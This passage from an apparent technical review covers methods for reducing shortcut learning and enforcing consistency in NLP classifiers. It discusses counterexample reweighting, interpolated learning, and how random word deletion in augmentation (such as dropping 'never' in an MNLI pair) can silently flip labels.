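Training no longer pushes the model to rely on overlap, and the push to rely on structure almost doubles. But the result now depends heavily on 30 pairs. A wrong label on one of them counts 32 times, and a large network may memorise all 30. The method also requires knowing which pairs are counterexamples. When the shortcut is unknown, the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong can help identify the counterexamples.

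*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) mixes the features of typical examples with those of counterexamples that have the same label. This makes the shortcut a less reliable guide during training and avoids giving a few examples so much weight. The method improved accuracy on counterexamples without reducing it on the rest.

### Edits that should change the answer

Training a model to ignore changes in wording could also teach it to ignore changes in meaning. The risk depends on how researchers create the reworded training examples.

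Random tokenization is the safest way to vary the input without changing the right answer, because the text stays the same. Random deletion is riskier. In MNLI, the premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me". Deleting one of the hypothesis's five words at random has a one in five chance of removing "never", which changes the right label to entailment. The consistency penalty then trains the model to give both versions the same output. The intent classifier in *Why Agent Caching Fails* was trained on variants with deleted words, and Li and colleagues included deletions among their edits. Synonym lists and paraphrases written by a language model can also introduce this kind of error, but less often.

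Even if every variant preserves the original meaning, a penalty on differences doesn't train the model to respond to "not". Only the task loss can do that, and only if the training data contain examples where a small edit changes the label. A large λ reduces the relative weight of the task loss. Dong and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested edits that were meant to preserve meaning, so their results don't measure whether their models had become worse at detecting an added "not". The 15-point fall in clean accuracy on film reviews is consistent with some loss of sensitivity, but it could have other causes.

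A contrastive loss is meant to teach a model both to ignore changes in wording that don't affect the answer and to notice those that do. The version Sadrieh tested trains the model's features to be more similar for two wordings of the same example than for examples with different answers. This improved accuracy but didn't reliably reduce variation between wordings. The examples with different answers were also different questions, which are usually easy to tell apart. To learn that one word can matter, a model probably needs pairs that differ only in that word, such as a sentence with and without "never", each with its own correct label.
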